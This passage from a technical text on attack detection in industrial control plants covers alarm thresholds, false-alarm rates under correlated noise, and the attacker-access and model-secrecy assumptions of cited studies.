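Moving a threshold slightly away from its most accurate position reduces accuracy only a little and can make the detector less sensitive to changes in the normal noise. For example, if a detector without memory has a threshold of 5.1 standard deviations and the noise becomes 10% stronger, it raises about ten false alarms a month instead of one. Raising the threshold by 10% in advance avoids this increase, but also lets an attacker cause a 10% larger deviation without triggering an alarm.

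Raising the threshold is unwise if the attacker can make the attack readings look more normal. In the running example, raising it from 2 to 2.2 helps if the mean of the normal readings rises. But if the attacker lowers the mean of the attack readings from 4 to 3, the detector misses 21.2% of them at 2.2 and only 15.9% at 2. A higher threshold is usually the wrong precaution against an intruder who wants to stay hidden, because that intruder controls the attack readings.

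A lower threshold narrows the attacker's range but causes more false alarms, and whether those are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Urbina and colleagues describe earlier work in which the controller responds to an alarm by ignoring sensor readings and relying on its model instead. The designers made sure that this response to a false alarm could never make the plant unsafe. In a plant that is unstable without feedback, the same response could by itself cause an accident, so the designer would need a different one before lowering the threshold.

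### What to check on the real plant

The false-alarm calculations assume independent residuals, and detectors with memory rely most on this assumption. Suppose successive residuals have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the model responds too slowly. A detector with separate sums and an allowance of 0.5 that should raise one false alarm a month would then raise one every few minutes. A designer can measure the correlation in attack-free data, which should include start-ups, changes of season and worn equipment. The designer can also use these data to check whether the model still fits away from its usual operating point. The models in both tank studies are linear approximations around one set of water levels.

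The designer also has to find out which readings and commands an attacker can reach. According to Anand and colleagues, studies commonly assume the attacker alters either the sensors or the actuators but not both, which leaves out the covert attacks that no detector can expose. Cryptography can protect the signals, but Anand and colleagues warn that it can add delays that make a control loop unstable, so it needs testing on the loop it will protect.

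The controller redesign requires the sensors outside the attacker's reach to reveal every motion of the plant that doesn't die out by itself. If the attacker can reach all the sensors, the plant has to be stable without control. Huisman and colleagues also assume that noise never exceeds a fixed limit. Normally distributed noise has no such limit, so whatever limit the designer picks, the guarantee will occasionally fail. The plant also shouldn't have zero dynamics that grow.

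Secrecy helps only if the attacker can't get the plant's parameters from manuals, suppliers or a similar plant elsewhere. The operator's model also has to be accurate. If the operator's value of $a$ is off by 0.1, the residuals in normal operation contain the same kind of extra variance as the residuals from an attacker whose estimate is off by 0.1, so the detector can't use that variance to tell an attack from normal operation.
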